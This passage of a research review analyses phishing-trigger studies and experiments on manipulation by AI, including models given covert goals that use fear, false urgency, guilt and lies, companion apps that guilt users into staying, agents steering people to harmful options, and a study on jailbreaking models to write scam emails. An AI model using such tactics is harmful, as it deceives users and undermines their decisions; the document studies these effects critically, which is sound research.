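Bukhsh and colleagues found nearly the opposite for urgency and authority. They recruited 164 people in Pakistan through social networks and asked them to judge whether each of 43 emails was legitimate or phishing (28 were phishing). Participants mistook 69.5% of the urgent phishing emails for legitimate ones, compared with 52.9% of the others. They mistook 69.3% of the phishing emails that used authority, compared with 62.9% of those that didn't. The closest the study came to testing fear was emails with risk cues, such as a possible financial loss. These fooled people slightly less often than the rest (63.6% against 67.8%).

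Judging by the number of responses, 23 of the 28 phishing emails contained urgency, so its large effect comes from a comparison with only five emails. If two of those five happened to be easy to spot, they could account for much of the effect. Since 16 of the 28 emails used authority, at least 11 must have combined it with urgency. The apparent sender mattered about as much as the triggers did. People accepted 74.1% of phishing emails that claimed to come from communication services such as Gmail, but only 61.5% of those that claimed to come from social media.

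The statistical test is also a poor choice. Bukhsh and colleagues used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two groups rather than their averages. For yes-or-no answers, the spread depends only on how far the rate is from 50%, so the test would find no difference between an email type that fooled 30% of people and one that fooled 70%. All the rates here are above 50%, so a difference in spread does reflect a difference in rates, but the test still doesn't account for how few emails there were.

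Above all, participants knew they were looking for phishing and had nothing at stake. Whether they called an email legitimate also doesn't show whether they would have done what it asked.

### Twelve people and five stories

Omer and Pöhn's August 2026 study is the most recent comparison. It had only 12 participants, so its ranking is the easiest to overturn. In text messages, fear came first with 25% and greed tied for second with 16.7%, a difference of one person's answer. In both kinds of email, greed was well ahead of fear.

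Even the largest gaps between email factors are uncertain. Nine of the 12 participants said they would respond to the greed message in a tailored email, and four said they would respond to the authority message. If those four were among the nine, five people answered the two messages differently, all in favor of greed. Chance alone would make all five differ in the same direction about one time in 16. If some participants responded only to authority, a gap this large would be even more likely to arise by chance.

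More participants would fix that problem but would not separate the effect of each trigger from the effect of its story. A larger sample still would not show whether people respond more to greed than to fear or just like Amazon discounts more than they worry about PayPal.

Fear made up 56.2% of the reasons participants gave for responding to the fear messages, but security concerns were the most common reason for refusing (34%). One participant would have opened the payment app to check the account instead. Fear can therefore affect readers strongly but barely change the response rate, if it makes some people more likely to click the link and others less likely.

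### Why the results conflict

Studies probably disagree partly because they tested different populations. Baki and Verma list a 2019 study of 158 people in which older participants (average age 62) were most susceptible to reciprocity and younger ones (average age 22) to scarcity. Workers, students and people recruited on social media may well differ in similar ways. But Wright and colleagues tested university students, as did Butavicius and colleagues, and they still disagreed about whether authority beats scarcity.

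Those two studies also measured different outcomes. Hable et al. (2024), in *Contextual Influences on Phishing Susceptibility*, note that some researchers equate susceptibility with clicking, while others include giving away a password. Authority lowered compliance in the study that counted students who entered login details, and raised it in the study that counted clicks by British employees. Perhaps an official tone gets people to look at a page but makes them wary when they are asked for something. That would fit the photocopier experiment, in which an empty reason worked only for a small request. No study in the table compares the effect of authority on clicks and on passwords in the same email, so this is a guess.

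*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* suggests that people have become used to urgency and authority and now resist them. The dates partly fit this explanation, since scarcity worked on American students in 2014 and urgency did nothing in a heavily trained workforce in 2024. But if training had mainly taught people to distrust urgency, urgent emails should have lost more effectiveness over the year than the others. Instead, the paper reports that all the cues it tested lost effectiveness at a similar rate.

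The university logs that Hydari and colleagues analysed are also evidence against this explanation. Employees there saw a training page as soon as they clicked, but the tendency to click again on the next email was stronger with urgency cues and weaker with curiosity and authority cues. The training pages therefore did not make urgency especially easy to resist.

Sommestad and Karlzén calculate that 99.2% of the variation between the susceptibility rates in their review reflects something other than sampling error, so chance in the choice of people can't explain much of it. Chance in the choice of messages could matter more. Williams and colleagues compared nine emails, the Pakistan study 28 and the workplace study 31, and in each case the emails differed in much more than their triggers. When the rate varies five- or sixfold between stories and a trigger changes it by a percentage point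 or two, whichever trigger happens to appear in the most effective stories will look strongest.

That is the most likely explanation for most of the conflict. It predicts a different order in almost every study, as the table shows, and needs no special theory about students, training or national culture. It also fits the one experiment that avoided the problem, because Wright and colleagues tested authority in a single story and its effect might differ in another.

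On present evidence, no trigger reliably beats the others. This counts against the stronger version of the trigger view, that a few triggers work nearly everywhere. The pooled figure of 2.6 still supports the weaker version, that a trigger of some kind often increases compliance.

### A test that could settle it

None of these studies randomly assigned triggers to LLM-written messages and then recorded what people did. Czybik and colleagues varied personalisation, Bethany and colleagues kept urgency the same for both writers, and Francia and colleagues let the model choose the triggers.

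An LLM would make the right experiment much easier to run, because the main thing missing is a large number of stories. Researchers could collect 100 ordinary workplace situations and have a model write five versions of each, one plain and one for each of the four triggers. Every version of a story would keep the same sender, link and request. The authority version would add only a mention of the manager who wants the task done. Before the experiment, separate readers would check that each of the 500 texts contained the intended trigger and no other.

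The number of stories matters because a trigger's advantage will vary between them. Suppose urgency beats authority by 2 points on average, but this lead has a standard deviation of 4 points from story to story. With *k* stories, *n* emails per trigger and an average compliance rate of *p*, the standard error of the estimated lead is approximately

√[ 0.04²/*k* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ].

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point lead, a test needs a standard error of no more than about 0.7 points. Sending more emails shrinks only the second term. With 31 stories or fewer, the first term alone is too large, so no number of recipients would be enough. With 100 stories and an average rate of 11%, each trigger needs about 5,600 emails, or 56 for each version of each story. The five versions together need about 28,000 emails, or ten for each of 2,800 employees.

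Each employee would get every story at most once, in a random order and at random times. As in the invoice and laboratory-supplies example, each story should go to people whose work it fits and people whose work it doesn't, to show whether fit changes how the triggers rank. To test the training explanation directly, the researchers could randomly give half the staff a lesson about false deadlines beforehand and the other half an equally long lesson about something else.

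The emails should lead to a harmless page that records clicks and attempts to enter a password without storing the password. For each version, researchers would calculate the percentage of everyone assigned to it who clicked, the percentage who tried to enter a password, and the percentage who reported the email to the security team. They would then know whether authority raises clicks and lowers password entry.

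Including genuine emails with the same triggers would also help. Experiments that send only phishing emails can't show whether a trigger makes people worse at spotting fraud or just more willing to comply with any email. If a trigger increases responses to genuine and fake emails equally, it has only made people more compliant. In the laboratory study by Butavicius and colleagues, students could not tell spear phishing from genuine emails at all when both used authority.

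The researchers should also publish their plan in advance, including which of the many comparisons is the main one. None of the 48 papers in Sommestad and Karlzén's review described registering its design beforehand, and only two mentioned making their raw data available.

The most informative result would be how much each trigger's lead varies between stories. If the standard deviation were close to zero, the triggers would rank the same way in almost every story, and the trigger view would be right. If urgency beat authority by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 and normally distributed leads, authority would still win in about three stories out of ten. Someone choosing a single message would then gain more from testing a few stories than from looking up the best trigger.

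## Whether manipulation by an AI works better than plain argument

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. A warning that course registration closes on Friday is useful information if it is true, but manipulation if the writer invented the deadline. Almost every deadline in phishing tests is invented, so these tests can't show whether an honest appeal would work as well. An AI in conversation can give people good reasons to act, or it can frighten and rush them. If manipulation gets more compliance, training an AI on results will tend to make it manipulative, even if nobody intends that.

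### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as skipping that step by deceiving them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes a similar distinction. It describes rational persuasion as having an open goal, relying on relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaving people room to think, and manipulation as exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information so that they don't reason properly.

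Manipulation always harms the process by which people decide, because it undermines their ability to decide for themselves. It harms the outcome only if it works and the new belief or action is bad for them. If an AI invents a deadline to get someone to book an overdue medical check-up, the process is harmful but the outcome may be good. An honest argument can also lead to a bad outcome, for example when it persuades someone to make a well-reasoned investment that loses money.

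Akbulut and colleagues measure two harms of AI manipulation separately. Propensity measures how often a model uses manipulative cues, and efficacy measures how far people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it. Efficacy includes changes that honest arguments produced.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. Each participant considered one of three subjects. In public policy, the question was whether to support a national policy. In finance, it was how to split an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, it was which of two invented food supplements to prefer. The experiment had five steps:

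1. Participants gave their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A random third talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another third talked to a model that had only the covert goal. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments and used no AI. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges.
3. Participants gave their view again.
4. They decided whether to make an in-principle commitment, such as signing a petition or asking to consult an adviser.
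5. They decided whether to give up bonus money by donating it, investing it or exchanging it for a trial of the supplement.

A belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint towards the model's goal. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, and participants learned this afterwards.

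The researchers looked for eight cues.

| Cue | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes people feel that they have done wrong, or would by not acting |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates or invents a danger |
| Othering and maligning | Unfairly blames or belittles another group |
| Doubt in the environment | Undermines trust in other people, the media or institutions |
| Doubt in one's perception | Undermines people's trust in their own memory or judgement |
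| False promises | Offers a reward it cannot ensure |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses people to follow a group's norms |
| False urgency or scarcity | Presses for a decision by stressing limited time or supply |

Fear and urgency are on this list, but authority and curiosity are not.

In the public policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one of these cues in 30.3% of the model's responses when researchers told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. When the researchers replaced the participants with an AI playing their part, both rates more than doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%. In those simulated conversations, a model asked only to help the person decide used cues in 1.9% of responses. A covert goal alone therefore seems to produce some manipulation.

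The next table gives the percentage of people in each group who showed each outcome, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Subject | Outcome | Told to manipulate | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| | Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| | Signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| | Donated bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
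| | Belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| | Invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| | Belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| | Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| | Gave up bonus for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In public policy, both AI groups changed more beliefs and got more signatures than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two AI groups. AIs instructed to manipulate did significantly better than those given only the covert goal on three outcomes: strengthening beliefs about finance, and both kinds of belief change in health. The instruction made no significant difference to any commitment or payment.

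Manipulation may still add to an AI's influence on what people do. The group whose model was told to manipulate was at least slightly ahead on all twelve outcomes. In public policy, each AI group had about 1,190 people, so the experiment could reliably detect a rise in donations from 14.6% only if it reached about 19%. Both groups also encountered manipulative cues. If cues occur independently and a conversation has five responses, about 84% of conversations in the first group would contain a cue, compared with 37% in the other. The difference between the groups would then be only about half the effect of encountering a cue.

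The health results are the best evidence for manipulation here. The model told to manipulate flipped 14 points more beliefs than the model given only the covert goal, with a 95% interval from 8 to 21. But the covert-goal model did unusually badly on health, where it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards. Participants rated it 2.78 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 3.32 for the model told to manipulate. In public policy, both the ratings (4.32 and 4.36) and the results were nearly equal. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards made the model less engaging on health. The instruction to manipulate may have improved the conversation in ways unrelated to the cues. The researchers counted cues only in public policy, so it is unclear how often the model used them in health.

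Both models hid their goals, so neither AI group received plain argument as Akbulut and colleagues define it. The experiment instead compares more manipulation with less. The covert-goal model was also told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, an instruction the paper mentions only for that group, so the two models may have differed in honesty as well as in their use of cues.

### Why fear went with less change

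Akbulut and colleagues also examined how manipulative cues correlated with outcomes in the public policy conversations. When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action it was promoting. When it maligned a group or raised doubts about the media and other people, they were more likely to change their beliefs. These correlations don't establish that appealing to fear makes a message less persuasive or that raising doubts makes it more so.

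But the researchers did not assign individual cues at random, so these results are only correlations. A model may appeal to fear because the person is resisting. In an invented example, half the people are open to the model's argument and 60% of them change their minds, while the other half are resistant and 20% change theirs. Suppose fear has no effect on anyone, but the model uses it with 10% of the open people and 40% of the resistant ones. Fear would still appear to make the model less persuasive, because 28% of the people who met an appeal to fear would change their minds, compared with 44% of those who did not.

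The correlation with doubt could arise in the opposite way, because someone who complains about the press gives the model something to agree with and may already have been easy to convince.

The cue counts are also uncertain. When the researchers compared the AI judge with human readers, it was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on borderline ones. On a small sample, experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with ordinary readers was slightly below 0. If people can't agree on what counts as an appeal to guilt, a correlation between these appeals and belief change is hard to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many such correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

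### Companions that won't say goodbye

Experiments on companion apps, where users chat with an AI friend or partner, did assign individual tactics at random. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o pose as a user, chat briefly with characters and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation to keep the user chatting, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

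The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4. Each person said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that there is something left to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 1.59 | 63 |
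| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaint about leaving so early | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation significantly longer than the neutral one. The hint did best by a wide margin, producing about 16 times as many messages but only six times as much extra time.

De Freitas and colleagues class the hint as an appeal to the fear of missing out, but it seems to work through curiosity. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised self-reported curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked equally well after a 5-minute conversation and a 15-minute one, so people did not need to be attached to the companion. Some of the messages in the first experiment came from people who were angry and wrote back to object. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, although 15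 minutes may be too short an acquaintance for a plea to make people feel guilty.

In these experiments, manipulative replies drew more engagement than a polite goodbye, but they weren't compared with plain argument. No group received an honest reason to stay, such as an offer to finish a topic the user had enjoyed. A demand or a hint also calls for a reply, while a neutral goodbye closes the conversation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Much of the extra engagement may have been people trying to leave politely.

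It is debatable whether the hint is manipulation. A companion that really has something interesting to add is giving the user a reason to stay, as novelists do for readers at the end of a chapter. De Freitas and colleagues count it as manipulation because it plays on emotion when someone has already decided to leave. People who read the exchange agreed to some extent, rating the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

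People did not hold the hint against the company, though. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the six exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 43 out of 100 for the hint and 46 for a neutral goodbye, which was not a significant difference. When the app pretended to hold the user back, the average was 74. A company that tracks both engagement and complaints would therefore tend to keep the hint and drop the cruder tactics. Curiosity is not one of Google DeepMind's eight cues, so counting those cues could miss the tactic that worked best here.

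### Hidden goals without special tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI needs a list of psychological tactics to mislead people. Their 233 participants imagined themselves in financial situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

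One agent tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering the person to a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation strategies.

In emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful agent, 42.3% with the agent that had a hidden goal, and 41.5% with the agent that had both a hidden goal and the strategies. In financial situations, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative agent and much lower with the helpful agent, though the paper reports that lower figure as 35.8% in its summary and 28.3% in its results.

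Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to do harm, which is well supported, at least for choices with no real consequences. Their second conclusion, that the strategies added nothing, is less certain because each manipulative agent handled only about 114 financial decisions. Even if these decisions were independent, the strategies could have made the agent anywhere from about 14 points worse to 11 points better at steering people to harmful options.

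The agent without the list did not rely on plain argument either. It had instructions to consider vulnerabilities linked to the participant's personality before choosing what to say, and GPT-4o can presumably use common manipulation tactics without a list. The helpful agent never argued for a harmful option. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the AI's goal much better than the effect of its methods.

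The third agent, which had the list, used urgency in only 3.0% of its responses in financial situations and 0.3% in emotional ones. It more often tried to make people feel good, in 29.8% and 45.8% of responses. The list may have made the agent's motives easier to detect. In the financial situations, 28.9% of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose agent had only the goal. That is a difference of about six people, so it may be due to chance. Most users of both manipulative agents still described them as helpful.

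### Eight weeks of hints against one open conversation

Open persuasion worked far better than covert persuasion in a much larger test. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After a month of ordinary use, they randomly divided the voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

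Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts amounted to about 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) for the covert persuasion and 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) for the open conversation.

People could tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them, rating it 1.55 standard deviations higher on persuasive intent than other participants rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. It still changed their minds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI persuasion depends on going unnoticed. The covert chatbot did not go entirely unnoticed either, since its users rated it slightly more biased than users of the unmodified chatbot rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it.

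However, the two treatments differed in several ways besides whether the goal was hidden. Although the researchers tried to create openings for the topic, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. When it did come up, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The open group also took the survey immediately after their conversation, while people in the covert group might have last seen an argument weeks before.

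Velez and colleagues could adjust for the first of these differences. Among people who received the covert argument because of the experiment, they estimate an effect of 0.068, still a fifth of the open argument's effect. Among people who'd had a suitable opening in the last day before the survey, the adjusted estimate rose to 0.14. That comparison is weaker evidence because it depends on what people talked about, but it suggests that timing explains part of the gap.

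A side experiment supports this reading. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced view or presented social media more positively. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot can therefore be fairly persuasive when people discuss the subject with it at length. The eight weeks of hints probably had such a weak effect more because they were brief and rare than because they were secret.

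### When there is no honest case to make

An honest chatbot can draw on respectable arguments for or against basic income, but it quickly runs out of arguments for a false claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When the models were allowed to lie, they could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and truth had no consistent advantage. The models were much less effective at promoting the theories when instructed to give only accurate information.

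Lying is a form of manipulation, so manipulation clearly beat honesty here, but only for the side that had few good honest arguments. This may explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. A phishing email has no honest case, since nobody can honestly argue that a stranger should have your password, while a charity appeal usually has a strong one. Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage over human persuaders mainly to how much information it supplied, and a charity with a good cause can supply a lot of information without lying. Manipulation probably adds little to a strong honest case and a great deal to a weak one, although no experiment here varied the strength of the case directly.

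### The comparison that is missing

To test whether manipulation works better than plain argument, researchers would need an AI to make the same request with and without manipulation, keeping the facts and length the same. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) used a control of this kind. Each of its 120 participants completed twelve tasks, some with manipulative replies and others with neutral replies of comparable content.

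A larger experiment could independently vary whether the AI states its goal at the start and whether it uses manipulative cues. The group with a stated goal and no cues would get plain argument in the full sense, which neither Google DeepMind's AI groups nor the companion experiments provided. Within the other groups, a computer could randomly choose which responses contain an appeal to fear. A person's resistance could then no longer prompt these appeals, so a link between them and belief change would show their effect.

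The outcome measured should require people to give something up, such as money. If 14.6% donate after plain argument, as in Google DeepMind's covert-goal group, a study needs about 2,350 people with cues and 2,350 without for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 3 percentage points. The study can use the same 4,700 people to measure the effect of stating the goal, provided the effect of the cues doesn't depend on whether the goal is stated. Testing whether cues work better when the goal is hidden takes about four times as many people to detect an interaction of 3 percentage points.

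Half the requests should have a strong honest case, such as donating to a well-run charity, and half a weak one, such as donating to a charity that spends most of its income on fundraising. The researchers should also ask people a few weeks later whether they regret what they did. If a tactic raises both donations and regret, it has harmed the outcome as well as the way people decided.

### What companies do with the results

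AI companies need a view on this question before the evidence is complete because they have to decide which models are safe to release. Several have set risk thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind published earlier results from its experiment in the Gemini 3 Pro model card (the document that describes the model at its release) and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets its thresholds for severe risks.

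AI companies have disagreed about whether their safety frameworks should cover persuasion. OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

A company that does set a threshold has to choose what to measure. It can count manipulative cues at little expense, using simulated users before any real people are at risk. Akbulut and colleagues note that these counts could replace experiments on people if they predicted how many people change their minds. But in the public policy domain, the rate of cues more than tripled without a significant change in outcomes, so a low count offers little reassurance. A high count still matters to anyone who objects to manipulation regardless of its effect.

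A different weakness of measuring efficacy is that the result depends on the comparison. The cards strengthened beliefs in 58% of people in health but only 17% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the health cards looked like reviews from ordinary users. The same model can therefore look harmless or alarming depending on how persuasive the cards are. Results in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a threshold tested only on Americans could fail elsewhere.

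Velez and colleagues argue that companies and regulators should also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. They cite an Anthropic analysis from September 2026 in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. If such conversations stay rare, even a very persuasive model will change few votes. But a company can count them only after release, when it has already made the decision that the threshold was meant to inform.

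## Whether clicks and pledges stand for real harm

A message that gets many clicks in a test looks dangerous, but nobody in the test has lost anything. For a real phishing email to cost someone money, it has to get past the spam filter, the recipient has to click and hand over something useful, and the criminal has to turn that into money before anyone intervenes. The expected loss from one email is roughly

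*arrives* × *clicks* × *gives information* × *theft succeeds* × *amount taken*,

where the first four terms are probabilities and each applies only to emails that passed the step before. Most tests measure the second term, and some measure the third.

One view is that tests understate the danger, because participants have often had training or a warning. The other is that tests overstate it, because organisers switch off filters and a click does the participant no harm. Both can be true of the same test, because a warning affects how many people click, while a filter affects how many emails reach them. In the Braunschweig experiment, for example, staff received a warning in advance and every email bypassed the filter. If a warning halves the click rate from 10% to 5%, and the filter would normally stop 95% of such emails, the test shows half the real number of clicks per email delivered but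 ten times the real number per email sent.

### Rates from different campaigns

Hydari and colleagues analysed university logs that cover several of these steps. The logs record 192,840 emails to 19,341 faculty and staff between June 2016 and February 2020, before current LLMs existed.

| Action | Share of emails | Campaigns included |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 35.15% | Those that tracked opening |
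| Clicked | 12.47% | All 17 |
| Submitted login details | 2.99% | Those where people could submit them |
| Reported | 5.62% | All 17 |

The 12.47% click rate and the 2.99% rate of giving away login details come from different sets of campaigns, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that 24% of people who click go on to give away their details. Suppose ten campaigns had no login page and got clicks from 15% of recipients, while seven had one and got clicks from 9%. The average click rate would be about 12.5%, as in the logs. If 3% of recipients in the seven campaigns submitted their details, that would be a third of the people who clicked, not a quarter. Multiplying the open rate by the click rate would also be wrong, because the 12.47% is already a share of all emails, not of those opened.

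The company experiment in *Phishing in Organizations* avoids this problem because it counted both steps for the same 117,864 emails. Employees clicked on 5.67% of them and took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, on 4.14%. Since 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action, a click was a fairly good stand-in for a compromised account in that company. There is no reason to expect the same percentage elsewhere, because it depends on what the linked page asks for and how believable it looks.

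Although the rate of dangerous actions was 4.14% per email, 25.4% of employees took at least one over the 15 months. If all employees had been equally likely to take one with each of the eight emails, about 29% would have done so. The actual figure is close to that, so the danger was not confined to a small group of careless people.

### Why the same people click again

If clicking on one test makes people more likely to click on the next, a series of tests partly creates the behaviour it measures. In the university logs, people who clicked on one email were more likely to click on the next, but some of them may just have been more trusting or had jobs that involved opening many links.

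Hydari and colleagues tried to separate these lasting differences from the effect of the click itself, which also opened a training page. They compared several estimates of how much one click raises the chance of another.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Increase in the chance of clicking |
|---|---|
| Only which email came next | 11.6 points |
| Also each person's earlier clicks and reports | 9.8 points |
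| Also lasting differences between people | 1.4 points |
| All of these | 7.1 points |

To adjust for earlier behaviour, the researchers used each person's record to predict how likely they were to click this time. They then gave more weight to people whose choice was unlikely given their record, which makes the records of clickers and non-clickers more alike. To adjust for lasting differences, they used each person's response to the first email as a sign of how prone they were to clicking, along with job, department and the kinds of email received.

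A simpler method, which compares each person only with themselves, gives the nonsensical result that a click lowers the chance of the next one by 8.8 percentage points. With about ten emails per person, one click noticeably raises that person's average, so their click rate on the remaining emails looks low by comparison.

Hydari and colleagues treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as the lower and upper limits of the true effect of an earlier click. They also say that lasting differences between people may explain 85% to 90% of the repeat clicking, but that share assumes the lower limit. At the upper limit, the earlier click would account for about 60% of the 11.6 points. The logs therefore don't show whether repeat clickers are mostly vulnerable people or people whom the tests have made less careful.

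To find out how much shared persuasive cues add to repeat clicking, the researchers scored the similarity of two emails by dividing the number of cues they shared by the number that appeared in either. An email with authority and urgency followed by one with urgency and curiosity would score one third. When two emails shared no cues, a click on the first raised the chance of clicking on the second by 4.1 percentage points. The increase was 7.0 points at the average similarity of 0.475 and 11.1 points when the cues were identical. These figures come from the method that gives the upper limit.

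A company that keeps reusing one kind of message may therefore find more repeat clickers than a company that varies its messages, even if their staff are equally careful. But the cues may not be what causes the repeat clicks, because the five of the 17 emails that had identical cues, curiosity and financial appeal, also used the same sort of template with a button.

The lack of consequences may matter as well. After a click, people who spent at least 20 seconds on the training page were 8.0 points more likely to click next time, compared with 6.9 points for people who left within ten seconds. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a friendly page teaches people that clicking is safe, though people chose how long to stay, so those who read the page may have differed in other ways. The increase was only 0.1 points when the page explained the emotion or mental shortcut behind the mistake and told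 people how to report such emails. If friendly pages do teach people that clicking is safe, a long series of harmless tests could produce more clicks than real attacks would, because a real theft gives people a reason to be careful.

### An analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks

*Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, September 2026) presents an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks as evidence that organisations should measure whether people leak login details and whether they report the attack, not just whether they click. The analysis comes from *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) by Pistachio, which sells phishing simulations and ran the tests itself.

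Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* reports 2,473,158 simulations sent to 1,288 organisations, but draws its findings from the 648 organisations with a complete 12-month record. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, the analysis of how behaviour changed covered 354,962 simulations, about a seventh of that total. This analysis compared overlapping but different groups of people at each stage instead of following the same people for a year.

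Clicks and leaks peaked at the six-month stage. By the 12-month stage, clicks had fallen by 27%, leaks by 41% and reports by 19%. Pistachio attributes the peak to harder and more frequent tests, and emphasises that people ended the year reporting emails 1.8 times as often as they clicked on them, up from 1.3 times at three months. After the peak, however, this ratio rose only because clicks fell faster than reports.

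Much of the decline could be due to people receiving fewer simulations, an average of 3.5 at the six-month stage and 2.8 at the 12-month stage. If the rates count people who clicked, leaked or reported at least once during a stage, this 20% drop in simulations could alone account for nearly all of the fall in reports, about three quarters of the fall in clicks and half of the fall in leaks.

Pistachio has a commercial interest in this argument, because its training would seem to fail for the first six months to a customer who judged it by clicks alone. Pistachio also sells the remedy it recommends, tests that adapt their difficulty to each person. Its competitor KnowBe4 (2026) analysed 42 million simulations and announced that a year of training can reduce susceptibility by 79%, to 4.2%. KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026) defines susceptibility as the share of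 employees who click, open or otherwise engage with a test. Each company emphasises a measure on which its own customers improve, and a before-and-after comparison can't show whether staff became better at spotting fraud or just at spotting that company's tests.

The advice is still sound, because a leaked password is closer to harm than a click, and a single report lets the security team remove the same email from other inboxes. But the leak rate alone doesn't measure the danger to an organisation. Pistachio found that 1.57% of people gave away their login details in their first simulation. If an attacker needs only one working password and people act independently, the danger at that rate depends heavily on the organisation's size.

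| People who receive the email | Chance of at least one leak at 1.57% | Chance if training halves the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55% | 33% |
| 500 | More than 99.9% | 98% |

Training that halves the leak rate would therefore protect a small firm noticeably but a large one hardly at all, unless someone reports the email in time or a stolen password isn't enough to log in.

### AI-written emails to older volunteers

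Most phishing tests involve students or employees, but much of the public concern is about older people. In 2025, Reuters journalists and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, tested AI-written scam emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them (11%) clicked a link in at least one email (Heiding and Lermen, 2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*). With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 18%.

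The researchers call these 12 people "compromised", but the link led to a page that explained the study, so nobody had the chance to give away money or bank details. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently given his card details to a real scammer, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. A person who does everything a scammer asks may still lose nothing if the bank blocks the payment, and click counts don't record whether that happens.

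The Reuters article, which Carrier Management (2025) republished, gives the 11% alongside a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of simulated phishing emails in 2024. But the 11% is a share of people, each of whom received up to three emails, while the 5.8% is a share of emails. The older volunteers clicked on 12 of the 268 emails they received, or 4.5%. This is no evidence that they were easier to deceive than office workers, although the emails and circumstances differed.

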